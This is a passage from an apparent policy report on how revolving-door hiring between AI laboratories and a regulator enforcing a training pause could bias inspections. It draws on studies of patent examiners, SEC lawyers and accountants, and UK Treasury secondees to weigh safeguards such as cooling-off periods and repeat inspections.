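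The human capital theory applies only if the next employer values what the official learned in government. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants someone who knows how that regulator wins cases. A laboratory wants engineers who can train models, and a record of finding faults in other companies' models would add little to an engineer's value. The theory therefore seems weaker for laboratory engineers than for lawyers, though it may hold for engineers who hope to join an auditing firm.

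### Officials who leave for industry

The strongest evidence for capture comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide on patent applications later join the law firms that file them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

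Patent examiners were 12.6% to 17.6% (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) more likely to grant patents to firms that later hired them. The lower estimate accounts for how often each examiner grants patents and how often each firm's applications succeed. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within specialised groups, so examiners could not simply pick the good ones. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests they were worse.

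Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points. Presumably they did not know who would hire them and tried to stay on good terms with every firm that might. The effect was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners.

During a pause, laboratories would have little reason to recruit for large training runs, so a regulator's staff would have less reason to please them. The incentive to please them would grow as the restart approached, just when the regulator had to decide whether to allow it. Staff on leave from a laboratory already have a job waiting, so their incentive would be more constant.

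Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, seem to have been tougher in government if they later joined firms that do a lot of SEC defence work. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. Damages were 28% higher in cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for SEC defence work than in cases handled by those who joined a typical firm. Lawyers who joined firms with more of this work were also more likely to have charged the company's chief executive.

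Lawyers based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, showed some signs of leniency. The bigger limitation, repeated in the published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, is that the economists could study only cases the SEC had decided to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the same point in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

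Later work suggests that he was right to worry. Federal employees who leave an agency are banned from contacting it for one year, but only if their salary was above a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 and found that salaries in 33 agencies bunched just below that threshold. About half the staff there were willing to give up some pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the ban.

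The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. Once the rule applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, who had fewer outside options, took more enforcement action. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, because a lawyer who hopes to join a law firm may bring fewer cases but still fight hard in those that reach court, where future employers are watching.

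### Officials who arrive from industry

The most useful study for a pause also concerns the SEC, whose accountants check companies' financial statements. Most of these accountants used to work for one of the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most listed companies. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) uses the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 reviews to compare teams that included a former employee of the company's audit firm with teams that did not.

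The study examined financial statements that companies later had to correct, so each contained an error to find. SEC teams that included an accountant connected to the audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch the error. They were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that contained it, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to correct it. The effect faded over several years and was smaller for accountants who had worked elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC.

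These accountants were reviewing their former employer's clients, not the employer itself, and had no financial stake in the result. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*, attributes the bias to professional identity, which weakens as a recruit spends more years in government. Selling all of a recruit's shares would not remove a bias of this kind.

Two other studies found no harm from an industry background. deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms had much the same case outcomes as other SEC lawyers. That comparison used only 195 pairs of lawyers and cases, so it could have missed a modest effect. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 and found that agencies whose heads had worked in the private sector issued 53% more enforcement actions a year. These agencies were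 also more likely to issue complicated rules, which fits the idea that officials benefit from complexity. But presidents choose agency heads, and may pick people from business when they already want an agency to be more active.

The findings probably differ because the accounting study measured a tie to a particular firm, while the other two measured private-sector experience in general. General experience seems to do little harm and may help, but a tie to the company under review seems to be harmful.

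### Which evidence fits an AI regulator

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that researchers and politicians should stop treating the revolving door as a single practice, because its effects depend on the agency, the job and the time between posts. For a pause, it seems especially important whether anyone would notice a lenient decision and what the official's next employer would pay for.

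| Setting | Would others notice leniency? | What the next employer values | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Rarely, since supervisors approve most decisions | Knowledge of the patent office | Leniency towards future employers |
| SEC trial lawyers | Often, since cases are public | Skill in SEC cases | Tougher results in cases already filed |
| SEC accountants | Only if the company later corrects its accounts | Not studied | More missed errors where they had a tie |
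| Laboratory staff inspecting during a pause | Rarely, since the evidence is a company secret | Skill in training models | No data |

The SEC's temporary accountants seem the closest match to laboratory staff working at a frontier AI regulator. They are technical specialists from a few large firms, and an error they miss usually stays hidden. A frontier AI regulator would likewise recruit from about five laboratories to look for things those laboratories might not want it to find.

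Laboratory staff could be more biased than the accountants in some respects. Many would have left a laboratory only weeks earlier, and those on leave would expect to return. They may also have ties to more than one company. According to Zeki's data, described earlier, a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind went to Anthropic. But laboratories compete directly, so an engineer from OpenAI might be too harsh on Anthropic. The accounting study provides no evidence on this kind of bias.

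An expert biased by ties to a company can still catch more violations than an unbiased official who doesn't know what to look for. If those ties cut the chance of catching a violation by 30%, expertise has to raise that chance by about 43% to make up for it. That seems quite possible when the task is to spot a disguised training run in the company's computing records. An equally skilled engineer with no ties to the company would do better than either, so much depends on which staff the regulator assigns to each company.

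### Accountants at the British Treasury

A well-known dispute over temporary staff from industry arose in Britain in April 2013, when the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, criticised the Big Four accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax rules. UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013) summarises the committee's complaint that these people returned to their firms and advised clients on using the same laws to pay less tax. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee, called this a "ridiculous conflict of interest" and wanted the practice banned.

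The committee's main example was KPMG. *This is a ridiculous conflict of interest which should be banned* (Roxburgh, 2013) reports that the firm lent staff who worked on the Patent Box, a lower tax rate for profits from patented inventions, and then produced marketing brochures that presented the rules as a business opportunity to reduce tax. Jonathan Bridges, the KPMG adviser whom the committee singled out, denied looking for loopholes for clients, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*.

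The government rejected the criticism too. In Tax Journal's *PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'*, Jim Harra, a director at the tax authority, HMRC, said that there were very few visitors and that senior officials closely directed them. Treasury figures reported in Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) later supported him on the numbers, showing eight people from the four firms between 2012 and 2014.

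Having only eight people involved is a weak defence, because a single adviser can matter a lot when few others understand the rule. Nobody showed that the visitors had distorted the law, though, and the firms said they gave only technical advice. The complaint about how the firms could use the knowledge afterwards is better supported. Toynbee describes a more troubling American case, which *The New York Times* reported in 2021. Tax lawyers from the Big Four joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their firms' clients, and returned to the same firms with promotions.

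Temporary staff would have an advantage over the regulator when they returned to their laboratories. An engineer who had helped CAISI design its tests would know which dangerous abilities they measured and which they missed, as well as which kinds of computing records made inspectors suspicious. The regulator could replace its tests after each group left, but that would take up the permanent staff's time when they had least to spare.

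### Whether the regulator depends on companies anyway

Some critics of a pause think that hiring makes little difference because the largest companies would shape the rules anyway. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, argues that a government enforcing a pause would need the companies' technical help to define the banned activity, measure dangerous abilities and grant exceptions. The companies would therefore help to write the definitions, and could then accept rules that kept out smaller rivals. Mittal is a former Republican congressional staffer writing an opinion piece, and offers no evidence from AI regulation. But the argument is plausible for CAISI, which tests models only by agreement with the laboratories.

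The British tax dispute supports Mittal's premise. The committee noted that few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament relied on specialists such as those the firms lent. The four firms had 250 specialists in transfer pricing (the prices that parts of one company charge each other across borders), while HMRC had 65.

The best argument for hiring experts is that a regulator with its own engineers can write a first definition of "training", show it to the companies and judge their objections. Without such engineers, it has to choose between definitions that companies have supplied. People on loan from a laboratory help less than permanent employees do, because the company decides whether to lend them and when to call them back.

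A regulator with expert staff still depends partly on the laboratory, because only the laboratory has its computing logs and model files. Unless the law gives the regulator a right to more, an inspector can study only what the company hands over. Engineers would at least know which records ought to exist and notice if some were missing. But the SEC accountants also had plenty of expertise, and they still asked fewer questions about the accounts that turned out to be wrong.

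### Disputes over people with laboratory ties

Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 shows that critics may object more to a recruit's ideas than to a former employer. That March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, because they feared these ideas would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that the Commerce Department had rushed his hiring.

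Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was extremely qualified for the work on weapons risks that the president had ordered, and told VentureBeat that it would be a shame to lose NIST's best scientists over one appointment. The Commerce Department went ahead with the appointment in April, and its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, mentioned his earlier work at OpenAI. He had left the company about three years earlier, and the SEC study suggests that such a gap reduces the effect of an old tie.

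Many laboratory recruits would hold similar views about catastrophic risk, particularly those who volunteered because they supported the pause. If a regulator took in 30 such people in a few months, its existing scientists might see them as too strict, and the regulator would need those scientists to stay.

By 2026, laboratory ties had also become a political problem. Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director within days in April. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites sources who told *The Washington Post* that officials pushed Burns out because of earlier work at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

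Regulators can lose their independence to politicians as well as to companies. Temporary staff might help a little against political pressure, because someone with a well-paid job to return to risks less by refusing an improper order. But they are easy to remove, and an administration that disliked one laboratory could send that laboratory's staff back and keep a rival's.

### Moves from government into AI companies in 2026

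Several people who had shaped AI policy joined laboratories in 2026. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, went to OpenAI to lead a new policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). In Britain, Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government agency that funds research. He then gave up the ARIA post, and MPs asked how the arrangement had been approved. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safeguards meant to manage the conflict of interest had lasted five days.

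Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that AI companies hire former officials to get lax rules and lucrative contracts. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, found that companies in general won more government contracts after hiring former officials for top posts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reported that 298 of the companies in the S&P 500 had a former government employee among their directors or senior executives.

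None of this shows that Ball or Clifford favoured an AI company while in government. Neither inspected laboratories, so their moves are only indirect evidence about inspectors. But the moves show other officials that laboratories will hire people for their knowledge of government. That gives a regulator's policy staff, even those who could not train a model, a reason to think about a future employer.

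### Loss of staff when training restarts

Laboratories would want their engineers back as soon as the pause ended, which is when the regulator would be busiest. Suppose CAISSI has 40 permanent staff and 40 on leave from laboratories, and five companies submit new models in the first month after the pause. With all 80 staff, CAISSI could assign 16 people to each model. If the 40 laboratory staff left as soon as the pause ended, it could assign 8.

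Bank regulators have a milder version of this problem, with more of their staff leaving for private jobs in good times than in recessions. Restarting AI training would be a sudden boom for a few thousand people, and would probably draw some permanent staff away from the regulator too.

The knowledge lost when visiting staff left would be hard to replace. Even a junior oil inspector took at least a year to recruit and train, so a six-month pause would be too short to pass on most of what an experienced laboratory engineer knows. The regulator could keep the software and manuals its visitors produced, but it would have more trouble keeping the judgement needed to recognise when a company's explanation for a burst of computing doesn't make sense.

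Leave agreements could soften the loss of laboratory staff when a pause ends by running for, say, three months past the restart, with staff returning in groups. Laboratories would dislike this, but they would also want quick decisions on their models, so a regulator could reasonably ask for it before the pause began. Laboratories would be much less likely to agree once the engineers' managers had a restart date.

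Some benefits would remain after temporary staff left the regulator, because they could explain its requirements to their colleagues. Supporters of the revolving door argue that hiring former regulators improves compliance inside companies. Former regulators seem likely to reduce honest mistakes, but much less likely to stop a laboratory that wanted to cheat.

### Safeguards and their costs

The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period during which new recruits stay away from their former employer. The SEC's restriction lasts one year, but Kubic and colleagues found effects that lasted several years and reached the employer's clients. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* notes that the American Accounting Association, an academic body, stops people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years, which is longer than almost any pause would last.

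A permanent bar on inspecting one's own former laboratory would restrict a regulator fairly little if its recruits came from several companies. If ten recruits came from each of three laboratories, 20 of the 30 could take part in any inspection. If 25 of the 30 came from Anthropic, only five could inspect Anthropic. A regulator should therefore consider the mix of companies when hiring, even if that means turning down some good applicants. The conflict-of-interest statutes probably also bar staff on leave from inspecting their employer's rivals, so this approach suits people who have resigned and sold their shares.

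Restrictions on what staff do after leaving are less promising. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that doubling the one-year restriction on contacting an old agency would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. The rule also doesn't cover behind-the-scenes work. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that a former SEC enforcement chief could not appear before the agency for a year but could still advise colleagues and clients.

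A full ban on working for any laboratory would be much stronger, and would probably end recruitment. A one-year ban would cost the example researcher from the pay section about $1.5 million in salary and vesting shares. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose evidence of leniency is the strongest, warn against concluding that government should restrict later jobs, because restrictions can deter talented people.

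Checking officials' decisions looks like a better option. In the same model, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that doubling the chance of catching a lenient official cut leniency by 50% and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. CAISSI would lose about three of the 65 recruits in the highest earlier estimate, which covers two years. The model describes ordinary federal employees, so the numbers may not apply to laboratory staff. But checking reduces leniency so much more per recruit lost that its advantage would probably remain even if the numbers were far off.

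A regulator could check for overly lenient assessments by having a second team repeat a random sample of inspections without seeing the first team's conclusions. Repeating one in five would add about a fifth to the inspection workload. Publishing test results would also let outside researchers spot suspiciously lenient assessments, but CAISI would have to start publishing again.

Mixed teams are cheaper, since the regulator only has to assign people from different backgrounds to the same inspection, but they may not be enough. The SEC finding was about whole teams that included a connected accountant, and the other members evidently did not make up for the errors that person missed. It would be safer to keep the connected engineer off the team and have its members send the engineer technical questions in writing, so that there is a record of the advice.

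Permanent staff could lead each inspection and make the final decision, while visitors built tools and trained the permanent staff. Harra defended the Treasury's visitors on similar grounds, but permanent staff can direct visitors closely only if they understand the subject. The regulator would need several permanent employees who could follow an argument about training methods, and those are the people CAISSI finds hardest to hire. A regulator with too few of them should probably accept fewer visitors. A limit of one visitor for each permanent technical employee would be a sensible starting point, though no study has tested any ratio.

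Former laboratory staff should stay out of decisions about ending the pause. Their old employers would gain or lose more from the restart than from anything else the regulator did, and the public would distrust a decision that former staff had helped make. Excluding former staff would leave the people deciding with less experience of frontier training. Former staff could still give technical evidence if the regulator published it or at least showed it to experts with no ties to the laboratories.

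Letting temporary staff move into permanent jobs would address both the bias and the loss of knowledge. Someone who might stay has less reason to please a laboratory, and the SEC evidence suggests that old loyalties fade with years in government. A House bill from November 2026 would give Tech Force recruits a faster path to permanent federal jobs after their two-year terms (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Tech Force mainly recruits younger staff, for whom a federal salary is more competitive. Few experienced laboratory engineers would stay permanently on a federal salary once training resumed, but if five out of 40 visitors did, CAISI would keep some people who had run large training runs.
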